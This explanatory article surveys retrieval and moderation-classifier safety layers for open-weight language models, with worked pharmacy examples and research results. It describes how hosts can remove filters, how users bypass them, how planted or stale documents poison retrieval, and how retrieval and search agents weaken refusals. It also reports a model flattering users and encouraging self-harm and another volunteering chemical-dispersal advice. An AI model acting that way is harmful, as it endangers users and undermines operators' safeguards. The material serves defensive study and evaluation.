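# Retrieval components and moderation classifiers as safety layers around open language models

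## Open models, retrieval components and moderation classifiers

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People who build chatbots on such models often add safety components, called add-on layers, that run separately from the model. One is a retrieval component, which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. Another is a moderation classifier, or guard model, which is a second model that labels a prompt, document or response as safe or unsafe under a stated policy. Because these layers are separate from the underlying model, whoever runs the chatbot can install, replace or update them without retraining the model, but they protect only the copies of the model that someone runs with them.

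### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A language model continues the text it receives, one word or word fragment at a time. The result depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the continuations are useful. The software that runs the model is generic and easy to obtain, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

Most leading companies keep that file private and let people use the model only through an application or a programming interface (API). The journalist Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, compares this to renting a car without being allowed to examine the engine. The US telecommunications agency NTIA lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the developers that have published the file, though not always for their most advanced models. As Shivam points out, "open source"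 requires more than "open-weight", such as the training data and the full method the developer used to build the model.

Businesses and public bodies that hold a model's weights can control their own data, adapt the model and run it wherever the work requires, according to a July 2026 industry letter published by Microsoft. The letter also acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The most obvious is that publication is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times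 a month when the paper was written. A developer can take down the original file, but it cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have, and it cannot monitor what they do with them.

*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible: a large open-weight model may need more computing power than many researchers can afford, while a convenient interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use a model, whether or not its weights are open. The number of people who could run a given model on their own therefore depends partly on hardware and software, and changes as both improve.

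### Safety inside the weights and outside them

Developers usually try to make the model itself decline harmful requests through refusal training. After the model has learned to handle language in general, they train it further on examples chosen for safety, or on human judgements of its answers, until it is likely to respond to a harmful request with a refusal. This tendency is stored in the same weights that produce every other answer, not in a separate component, so any copy of the model file includes it.

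An add-on safety layer is a separate software component with its own files. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes "model-based" defences, which are hard to separate from the model, from "scaffolding-based" ones, which a developer releases alongside it. The distinction matters when a company publishes a model that resembles those it sells as a service. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that developers and enterprises will in some contexts need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into the models OpenAI serves itself. OpenAI calls the document a model card rather than a system card because many different parties will build the systems in which the models run.

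Tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal computation to alter its behaviour, can weaken or undo refusal training, even though that training is built into the weights. Further training for an innocent purpose can do the same. One advantage of add-on layers is that they can be updated faster than the model itself. Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models in October 2026, which Scovetta (2026) announced for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the two companies recommend input and output filtering partly because retraining a model and redistributing its weights may lag behind new threats.

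### Where the two layers came from

Retrieval was introduced to make language models more knowledgeable and accurate. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name, usually shortened to RAG. A model that keeps its knowledge only in its weights cannot easily revise that knowledge or show where an answer came from, and it sometimes makes things up. To address this, Lewis and colleagues connected a 400-million-parameter text generator to an index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Human evaluators then compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, with one question in each pair written with retrieval and the other without. They judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other version more factual in 7.1%. Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the index updates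 the system's knowledge without retraining. They did not design the system to screen out harmful requests, and they left later researchers to test whether retrieval helps or hurts with that.

Moderation classifiers descend from tools that websites used to police comments and posts. In December 2023, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta argued in *Llama Guard* that these tools suited chatbots poorly. None of them distinguished the risk in a user's request from the risk in the model's reply. Each enforced one fixed policy, customers could not retrain them because access was only through an API, and the underlying models were small. Meta trained Llama Guard, a language model of about seven billion parameters, to label both prompts and responses, and published its weights. An organisation that hosts a downloaded chatbot model could therefore host the filter too, without sending its users' messages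 to an outside company.

### The path of one message

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an advice chatbot on a downloaded model, and a customer asks how many paracetamol tablets she can take with a cold remedy. The chain is the operator, meaning that it runs the chatbot as a service and controls its software. The chain's application code passes the customer's message from one program to the next.

The first of these is the input filter, a moderation classifier placed before the underlying model. It reads the message and returns a label. To block the message, the application code has to act on the label, typically by sending a stock refusal and ending the process. An input filter can block a request whose wording reveals a harmful purpose, but the paracetamol question gets through because its wording reveals no such purpose.

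The retriever then ranks the collection's passages, which here might come from the chain's own medicine leaflets, against the question and returns the best few. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) used a far bigger collection of about 20 million paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and their retriever returned five for each question. An ordinary retriever scores passages only for relevance, so it does not block harmful ones. The operator can choose which documents go into the collection and can also run a classifier over the retrieved passages. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 for this, but they caution that it is less accurate on documents because it was trained mainly on responses, so they added a second model as a judge.

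The application code then assembles the prompt by filling in a template. An and colleagues write the step, together with the one that follows it, as

r = G(i ⊕ D<sub>k</sub> ⊕ q)

where q is the user's question, D<sub>k</sub> the k passages that the retriever returned, i an instruction such as to answer only from the documents, ⊕ the joining of these pieces by the template, G the underlying model and r its response. Without retrieval the formula shrinks to r = G(i′ ⊕ q), with a different instruction i′, and the model has only its weights to draw on. Assembly blocks nothing either. It can instruct the model to stay within the documents, but the instruction is only more text in the prompt, and An and colleagues found that models frequently added knowledge of their own in spite of it.

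The underlying model now produces a response, and its refusal training may lead it to decline. If it answers, the documents influence the answer but don't limit it to what they contain. On one test set, even the early system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This ability is useful for answering questions, but it also means that an operator can't rely on a clean document collection to guarantee clean answers, since the model can still draw on whatever it learned in training, good or bad.

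The output filter, a moderation classifier between the model and the user, checks each response before it reaches the customer. It can catch unsafe replies to safe questions, which the input filter cannot. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. If the output filter labels a response unsafe, the application code can withhold it and send a stock message instead; otherwise, the customer receives the response.

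### Who controls each layer

The same chain of programs gives very different protection depending on whose computer it runs on. In the first arrangement, the developer hosts the model and everyone else reaches it over a network. Developers usually offer closed models this way, and they can do the same with open-weight models. The developer can filter traffic, enforce rules of use and cut off customers who break them. If the weights are public, though, these measures apply only to people who choose to use the developer's service.

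In the second, another operator, like the pharmacy chain, downloads a copy and runs a service on it. Developers often distribute open-weight models as bare files, as Help Net Security reports, so the operator may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise have handled. Somebody may also have modified or repackaged the model before it reached the operator, and the developer's original safeguards may be missing. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise checking a cryptographic signature before relying on any test of the model's behavior.

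In the third, a user runs a downloaded copy on hardware they control, so the user is also the operator.

| Layer | Developer hosts the model | Another operator hosts a copy | User runs it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Developer | Operator | User |
| Retriever, documents and prompt template | Developer, or a business building on its service | Operator | User |
| Refusal training in the weights | Developer | Developer at first; the operator can change it | Developer at first; the user can change it |
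| Output filter | Developer | Operator | User |

In the first arrangement, a business that builds on a developer's service can add its own filters but cannot remove the developer's. In the last column, the developer controls no layer once the download is complete. It can still influence the starting point through the refusal training it put into the weights and its choice of whether to supply a filter with them.

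### Three sources of harm

The first source is the accidental bad answer. The pharmacy's customer means no harm, but the chatbot may give her the wrong dose. Retrieval helps here because having the right leaflet in the prompt makes a right answer more likely. A moderation classifier may offer little help. Meta trained the original Llama Guard on a policy with six categories of harm, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and suicide and self-harm, and none of them covers a wrong dose given in good faith. An operator could write a policy that did, but the classifier would then have to recognize a wrong dose itself.

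A hostile user of someone else's service wants harmful content and can send messages, but has no access to the operator's software. Both filters exist largely to stop such users. Retrieval was not designed for this and may increase the risk. An and colleagues found that a safe model combined with safe documents could still produce unsafe responses. Outsiders may also try to plant harmful documents in the collection, which the retriever could then pass to the model.

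A hostile user who hosts the model controls every program in the chain and has no reason to filter their own requests, so a filter's performance in tests hardly matters against them. Casper and colleagues nonetheless consider filters very valuable to release alongside open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's reasons are that filters help against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and give other developers something to build into products. This seems right, as long as nobody takes the benefit in those cases as evidence that filters would stop determined people with their own copy of the model.

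### Bypass and removal

Filters fail in two ways that discussions of open models easily confuse. The first is a bypass, in which harmful content passes although the filter is running. The classifier received the text and labelled it safe, perhaps because the user disguised the request or because the classifier made a mistake. Testers can count bypasses. If a filter flags 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts, its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 95%, and the other 50 prompts bypass it. If it also flags 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, its false positive rate is 2%. The underlying model may still refuse a prompt that bypasses the input filter, or the output filter may catch the response, so the recall of one filter does not give the failure rate of the whole system.

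Removal means that the filter does not run because whoever controls the software left it out or switched it off. No classifier checks the text, so raising recall from 95% to 99% would change nothing. Removal need not be hostile, since an operator who downloads only the model file and never installs a filter gets the same result as someone who deliberately turns one off.

The table shows who can bypass a filter and who can remove it. A hostile user of someone else's service can only try to bypass the filter, because only the host can remove it. A user who hosts the model can remove it, which Casper and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute both describe as trivial. Neither bypassing nor removing the filter changes the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever refusal training its copy contains. Overcoming that training requires either tampering with the weights or using prompts that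 defeat it, and closed models are also vulnerable to such prompts.

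## Attaching a retrieval component to an open model

To attach a retrieval component, the operator builds a collection of documents, an index for searching it, and code that passes text from the index to the model. Most of this work happens before customers start using the system.

### Preparing the documents

The operator first decides which documents the chatbot may draw on. For health or legal advice, the cautious choice is a closed collection, meaning a fixed set of documents that somebody has read and approved, with no live web search. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for questions about the iodine-based contrast agents that hospitals inject before CT scans. A language model drafted the entries from American and European guidelines, hospital protocols and research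 papers, and two radiologists corrected them. The collection came to 66 short passages. A pharmacy chain would need far more, along with a record of each leaflet's date and version, so that staff can withdraw a leaflet when the manufacturer changes its advice.

The operator then splits long documents into passages, since a customer's question usually concerns one paragraph of a leaflet. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, split a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer into passages of about 400 tokens (words or word fragments), following the document's own structure. Neighbouring passages shared 64 tokens, so a sentence near a cut would usually appear whole in one of them. Very short passages can separate a dose from the condition that limits it, such as "adults only", while very long ones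 mix the dose with unrelated text, which makes the dose harder to find and fills up the prompt.

Finally, the operator builds the index, which stores the passages in a form the retriever can search quickly. The form depends on how the retriever ranks passages.

### Ranking passages against the question

Keyword ranking scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. The usual formula, BM25, is older than chatbots and comes from search engines:

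score(q, d) = Σ<sub>t in q</sub> IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k<sub>1</sub> + 1) / [f(t, d) + k<sub>1</sub> × (1 − b + b × |d| / L)]

IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n<sub>t</sub> + 0.5) / (n<sub>t</sub> + 0.5)]

Here q is the question, d is a passage, and t is a word in the question. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the length of the passage, and L is the average passage length in the collection. N is the number of passages, and n<sub>t</sub> is the number that contain t. Engineers commonly set k<sub>1</sub> between 1.2 and 2, and b to 0.75.

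The IDF term gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 1,000 passages, a word that occurs in 40 of them, perhaps "paracetamol", has a weight of 3.2, while one that occurs in 600, perhaps "take", has a weight of 0.5. The constant k<sub>1</sub> limits how much repeating a word raises the score. With k<sub>1</sub> at 1.2 and a passage of average length, a second occurrence of a word adds 37.5% to its contribution, which always stays below 2.2 times that of a single occurrence. The constant b lowers the scores of long passages, because they contain more words of every kind.

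Embedding search compares meanings instead. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The retriever then computes

similarity(q, d) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u and v are the vectors of the question and the passage. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

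If a customer asks about "acetaminophen", the American name for paracetamol, BM25 won't match that word to anything in a British leaflet, but an embedding model will probably connect the two names. Embedding search is less reliable where exact wording matters, such as for product codes or for adult and child dosage tables that are worded almost identically.

Many systems therefore use both. Vollmer and colleagues merged the two ranked lists by giving each passage 1/(60 + rank) from each list and adding the two. A passage ranked fifth on both lists scores 0.031, higher than the 0.029 for a passage ranked first on one list and twentieth on the other. A slower model, called a reranker, then read the question together with each of the top 20 passages and scored them again, and the best five went into the prompt.

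An operator who hosts a model for privacy should check where the embedding model runs. Wada and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model, so the text of each query went to an outside company. In their main comparison, they also ran the language model, Llama 3.2 11B, on a hosted service, though they repeated part of the test on their own hardware. Fully offline systems are still rare in published radiology research, according to *Open-source offline-deployable retrieval-augmented large language model for assisting pancreatic cancer staging*. Vollmer and colleagues built their retriever from openly available parts, which an operator could run locally.

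### How many passages to pass on

After ranking, the retriever keeps the k best passages, even if the question has nothing to do with the collection. To prevent this, operators can set a minimum score and a fixed reply for when no passage reaches it.

Take the pharmacy customer who asks how many paracetamol tablets she can take with a cold remedy. Suppose k is 3, the cut-off is a similarity of 0.5, and the retriever finds these three invented passages:

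- **Passage A, 0.82:** the adult dosage for 500 mg paracetamol tablets, which is one or two at a time and no more than eight in 24 hours.
- **Passage B, 0.61:** a warning that the cold remedy already contains paracetamol and that nobody should combine it with other products that do.
- **Passage C, 0.34:** the adult dosage for ibuprofen tablets.

A and B pass, and the application code assembles a prompt like this:

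> Use only the passages below and cite the passage that supports each statement. If they don't answer part of the question, tell the customer so.
>
> Passage A: Adults: one or two 500 mg tablets, up to four times a day. No more than eight tablets in 24 hours.
>
> Passage B: This cold remedy contains paracetamol. Do not take it with other products containing paracetamol.
>
> Question: How many paracetamol tablets can I take with my cold remedy?

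In the earlier formula, r = G(i ⊕ D<sub>k</sub> ⊕ q), the first paragraph is i, the two passages are D<sub>k</sub> and the last line is q. The right response r is that she should take none.

| Cut-off | Passages in the prompt | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, B and C | The model may mix up the two painkillers' limits |
| 0.5 | A and B | The model has the dose and the warning |
| 0.7 | A | The model has the dose without the warning |
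| 0.9 | None | The customer gets the fixed reply, although the collection held the answer |

The strict cut-off of 0.7 is the most dangerous in the table because it removes the warning but leaves a passage that supports taking "up to eight tablets" on top of the paracetamol in the cold remedy.

Suppose another customer asks how much paracetamol he can give his dog. The chain's leaflets cover only people, and the best match is the adult dosage, with a score of 0.44. That is below the 0.5 cut-off, so the application code sends a fixed reply without calling the model, perhaps saying that the leaflets don't cover the question and that he should ask a vet. A cut-off of 0.4 would have put the human dosage in the prompt as evidence about a dog. Mistakenly calling the model with no passages could be as bad, because the model may answer from memory under the pharmacy's name.

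The figure of 0.5 has no general meaning, because each embedding model spreads its scores differently. An operator has to choose a cut-off by testing some questions that the collection answers and some that it doesn't. Wada and colleagues passed four passages to the model for every query, and Vollmer and colleagues passed five. Neither study describes a cut-off.

### Telling the model to stay within the documents

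A similarity score can show that a passage is on the right topic, but not that it contains the answer. When the documents only partly cover a question, the operator relies on the instruction.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested how much an instruction reduces unsupported claims. Each question had three parts, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a given grade average is enough, and the reference material covered one, two or all of them. Without guidance on how to use the material, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B made an unsupported claim on 90% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence that told it to answer only from the material and admit any gap reduced this to 6%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, the rate fell from 71% to zero. The instruction also led Llama to withhold an answer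 on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

This pilot is small, with 30 cases by one writer, but the effect is large. An and colleagues found that models often added their own knowledge despite such an instruction, but they were asking harmful questions, and their example instruction doesn't say what to do when the documents fall short. An operator should probably always include that guidance.

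The errors that remained in Mohammadi's test were harder to see. The models seldom added new facts, but they overstated claims in the material. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a flat statement that the required score is 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became a plain "no". In a pharmacy, the same kind of error could turn "most adults can take" into "you can take".

### Citations and grounding checks

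If the model cites a passage for each statement, readers can look it up. Vollmer and colleagues used their retrieval logs to measure how often citations pointed to a part of the guideline that the retriever had supplied. With retrieval, the figure was between 51% and 65% for four open-weight models and 89% for GPT-5. Without retrieval, it was zero by definition, because no passages were supplied. Even when a citation points to a supplied passage, the passage may not support the statement.

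A grounding check directly tests whether the passages support the answer. A program splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with the passages, using either another language model or a smaller classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Suppose the chatbot tells the first customer that her cold remedy contains paracetamol, that she should not take the tablets with it, and that she can start the tablets four hours after her last dose of the remedy. Passage B supports the first two claims, but neither passage supports the third, so the answer scores two out of three. The application code can then delete the unsupported claim, ask the model to try again or send the fixed reply.

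Such scores can understate how well the documents support an answer. Mohammadi tested RAGAS faithfulness, a standard automated measure of the share of an answer's statements that the documents support, on 20 answers. All 20 scored below 100%, including five that he had judged free of unsupported claims. The measure counts advice and admissions such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported, so an operator who blocked every answer below 100% would also block careful replies.

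Checkers are also unreliable on the exaggerations described above. In Mohammadi's last round of blind labelling, one model judge's verdicts matched his on 20 of 30 parts, and a stronger judge's matched on 22. When he rescored Llama's answers with the stronger judge, the share of covered parts with an added unsupported claim rose from 8% to 19%. An operator who reports a grounding rate should therefore name the checker and ideally compare a sample of its verdicts with a person's.

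### Controlled tests on open models

Vollmer and colleagues tested whether retrieval reduces false answers. They put 50 questions based on the mouth cancer guideline to four open-weight models and GPT-5, once with passages from the guideline and once without, so each model served as its own control. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each answer contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or invented details.

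| Model | False content without retrieval | False content with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% |
| All five | 42% | 4% |

The remaining 4% is ten false answers out of 250, with 50 answers in each cell. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, mostly in the three weaker open models. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were too small to be statistically significant. On 25 further questions about the same guideline, false content fell from 32% to 1%.

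The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In an earlier round, human experts flagged false content in only 1.3% to 10% of the open models' answers without retrieval, and in 7.3% of answers from a customised ChatGPT that could search the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues consider the later measure better. But their experts could tell 98.5% of the time which answers had used retrieval, so their ratings were not blind. The automated judge agreed closely with the experts, so it may share their bias.

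The test conditions were also favourable. The questions came from the guideline itself, and the top five passages included the relevant section 92% of the time. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section, false content disappeared, which suggests that some of the remaining errors came from the retriever. The reference answers came from the same 2021 edition as the passages, so a recommendation that had since gone out of date would still have matched them.

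Wada and colleagues found a smaller absolute change with a smaller model. They wrote 100 fictional consultations, and a radiologist who did not know which system had produced each answer checked the results. Eight answers from Llama 3.2 11B alone contained an error that could have changed a patient's treatment, such as a wrong dose or a missing contraindication, while none did with retrieval. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, the model alone suggested a total of 5 to 10 mL of contrast agent, but with the retrieved documents it gave a weight-based dose of 22.5 to 30 mL.

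Zero errors in 100 cases is encouraging, but a true rate of up to about 3% could also produce that result. One radiologist made the judgements, and the count left out errors too minor to affect treatment. Retrieval made the small model safer, but the same radiologist still ranked its answers with retrieval, on average, below those of all three larger commercial models in the comparison.

### Where retrieval fails

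In both of these studies, experts had chosen a small collection to suit the questions. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a general medical search, with a collection that combined research abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts examined answers to 200 questions from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieval. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and together the 16 covered just a third of the statements that a correct answer needed. Llama used only 28% of the relevant passages it received. Retrieval made both models' answers less factual and less complete, by up to about 6%.

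This result is compatible with the study by Vollmer and colleagues, but it shows that their 92% depended on the documents retrieved. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) measured the same dependence on harmless questions with five open models. The models answered 4% to 10% correctly without documents and 82% to 92% when given the passage containing the answer. Mixing in other passages lowered accuracy to between 20% and 33%. Better retrieval can recover some of the loss. Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the questions before searching, which raised Llama's score on one hard medical test by 12%.

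Sometimes the collection does not contain the document needed to answer a question. In the tests in *Sufficient Context* (2024), models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the passages were not enough, and the smallest model, the open-weight Gemma 27B, had particular trouble. A clear instruction to abstain helps a great deal when the answer is missing. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small open models such an instruction, and they answered no more than 1% of the questions when he removed the passages with the answer.

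A stale document is harder to deal with, because an old leaflet is as fluent and relevant as its replacement. Setiawan tested a similar situation by editing a genuine passage so that it supported a wrong answer. Under the same instruction to abstain, the models now answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name or number from the passage. The instruction prompts the model to consider whether it has enough information, and a wrong passage seems to provide it. Such an answer would also pass a grounding check, since it agrees with its source. Outsiders who plant documents in a collection exploit the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that harmful documents lowered the share of correct health answers.

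Setiawan also tried having the model abstain when its answer differed from the one it gave from memory. This cut the share of questions answered from misleading passages to 13.3%, but the models then answered only 33.4% of questions with good passages, down from 79.3%. A separate classifier that looked for contradictions between the passages and the model's remembered answer did about as well on misleading passages and kept more of the good answers, at 54.7%. It failed when the model remembered the same wrong answer that the passage contained. Setiawan presents neither check as ready for use. For now, the more dependable protection against a false passage is for someone to read the documents before they are added and remove them when they expire.

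## Testing whether retrieval makes answers more or less harmful

Reading documents before they enter the collection helps keep out false answers, but it may not prevent harmful ones. Even if the documents contain nothing harmful and the underlying model refuses harmful requests on its own, the model can still draw on its training, and retrieval changes the prompt it responds to. Several research groups have therefore given the same models the same harmful requests with and without documents.

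### Eleven models with Wikipedia

An and colleagues collected 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing test sets and sorted them into 16 categories, such as malware, fraud and physical harm. They put every question to eleven models, nine of them open-weight, and used Llama Guard 2 to label each response safe or unsafe. In one run, they gave the models no documents and told them to use their own knowledge. In another, they supplied five Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by BM25 and told the models to use only those. A third run, which allowed the models to use both the paragraphs and their own knowledge, gave nearly the same results as the documents-only run.

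Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Retrieval raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% of the questions (about 17 answers) to 9.2% (more than 500), and those answers spread from seven of the 16 categories to all 16.

To find out whether the documents caused the unsafe responses, the researchers also labelled each set of five paragraphs. They counted a set as unsafe if at least one paragraph contained a harmful answer to the question. After they checked the flagged paragraphs by hand, only 5.3% of the sets counted as unsafe, and most of those were about malware. The table shows the share of unsafe responses in each situation.

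| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
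| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The total for Llama-3-8B follows from its row and the share of safe sets:

unsafe rate = (0.947 × 7.9%) + (0.053 × 31.5%) = 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

The safe sets account for about 82% of this total. Each unsafe document is far more dangerous than a safe one, but unsafe documents are so rare that removing them all would have lowered the rate only to about 7.9%, assuming the affected questions then had the same rate as the rest.

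The 82% is high mainly because nearly all the sets were safe, which makes the share high for every model. It is 90% for Zephyr, even though safe documents made no real difference to that model, which answered many harmful questions anyway. The rise from 0.3% to 7.9% when Llama-3-8B was given only safe documents is stronger evidence against the natural expectation.

### How safe documents lead to unsafe answers

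An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and saw two behaviours. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it used a passage on why people deny climate change, and how to respond to them, to write a misleading speech denying climate change. In other cases, the model added harmful information of its own that it had not included when answering without documents.

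Gemma-7B looks like an exception, since safe documents slightly lowered its unsafe rate. The researchers tested how well the models used documents by asking 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs. Gemma answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the paragraphs didn't contain the answer. The other ten models answered at least 63% correctly and refused less than 5%. Much of Gemma's low unsafe rate therefore comes from its difficulty using any documents, which would also make it less useful to a pharmacy's ordinary customers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both the highest accuracy on these questions and the lowest unsafe rate with documents, so a model that uses documents well need not be unsafe.

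### Separating the answer from the topic

In that study the retriever chose the documents, so their content varied from question to question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves. Their benchmark has 346 questions in 20 categories of harm, which a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles that contain usable harmful information. Five open models answered each question under four conditions:

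- with no documents
- with one article that contained the answer
- with articles on the same topic, usually three, that did not contain it
- with random harmless articles, again usually three, on subjects such as birds or gardening

The researchers measured accuracy and harmfulness separately. Accuracy is the share of responses that conveyed the specific harmful information in a reference answer, so lower accuracy is better. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether responses conveyed that information, and two people who checked 100 responses agreed with it on at least 95.

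| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three moderation classifiers labelled each response, and the researchers counted it as unsafe if at least two flagged it. Every model had its highest rate of unsafe responses when the documents contained the answer. With articles on the same topic, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about the same as without documents, or lower. Phi's rate was slightly higher but still very low, while Qwen's was clearly higher. Random articles gave the safest results for all five models.

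Qwen's results show why accuracy and harmfulness should be kept as separate measures. With same-topic articles, its accuracy hardly changed but its answers became more harmful. This suggests that it added harmful material of its own that didn't match the reference answer. For example, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When it had same-topic articles, it noted that they lacked the details but offered advice anyway.

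The classifiers also left some accurate responses unflagged. Averaged over all models and conditions, about 24% of responses were accurate, but a majority of the classifiers flagged only 17%. Some of the accurate but unflagged responses described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and others gave the information but said it was for educational purposes.

Many of the refusals with random articles came from a lack of information. The model replied that its documents covered gardening and had nothing on the request. Such a reply is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the danger, and the model may stop refusing once the retriever finds a relevant passage. Llama conveyed the harmful answer in 0.3% of cases with random articles and in 41.3% with the relevant one.

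### Agents that do their own searching

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, and decide when to use them. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five models without retrieval to agents built on the same models, one searching Wikipedia and two searching the web. Four of the five models were small open-weight models with three to seven billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini. The tests included 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest and 250 harmful tasks from SafeArena. A separate evaluation model measured refusals and scored the safety of each response from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

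The SafeArena results for the Wikipedia agent were as follows.

| Model | Refusals without retrieval | Refusals with Wikipedia | Safety score without retrieval | Safety score with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 4.82 | 3.78 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 4.71 | 4.29 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 63% | 4.44 | 4.01 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 86% | 57% | 4.16 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 4.59 | 4.10 |

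The average refusal rate fell from 84% to 63% with access to Wikipedia, and to about 60% with either web agent. Adding instructions to consider safety before searching and again before answering raised the Wikipedia figure to 72%, recovering less than half of the drop. On 250 harmless prompts, web access made no significant difference to Llama's safety score.

A model can refuse less often without becoming much more harmful. On XSTest, Llama's refusal rate fell from 98% to 86% with retrieval from Wikipedia, but its safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81. Presumably, most of the answers it gave instead of refusing were fairly harmless.

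Yu and colleagues also claim, based on further tests with Llama 3.2-3B, that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". Retrieving a single document caused most of the drop in safety, and an agent that searched up to four times and took ten documents each time was only slightly less safe. Tuning the search raised the share of relevant documents it found from 16.8% to 49.7% on a separate fact-checking test, but this didn't make the agent less safe and sometimes made it slightly safer.

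These tests varied how much the agent retrieved and how well it searched. They did not compare documents that contain the harmful answer with documents that don't, or relevant documents with random ones, as the claim would require. The agents also received instructions about searching that the plain models did not, which may explain some of the drop. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the claim. An agent that searched Wikipedia by embeddings refused only 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 65% for the ordinary Wikipedia agent on the same model. The two agents ran on different software, so the cause is unclear, but how the system retrieves evidently matters.

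### Why refusals might weaken

An and colleagues suspect a mismatch between refusal training and retrieval prompts. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions asked directly. A prompt that asks the model to draw an answer from several documents resembles a different task, and relevant, respectable passages may make the topic seem acceptable. Once the model starts to answer, it draws on all its knowledge to give a helpful response. Yu and colleagues similarly propose that an agent's instructions to search and summarise may compete with its tendency to refuse.

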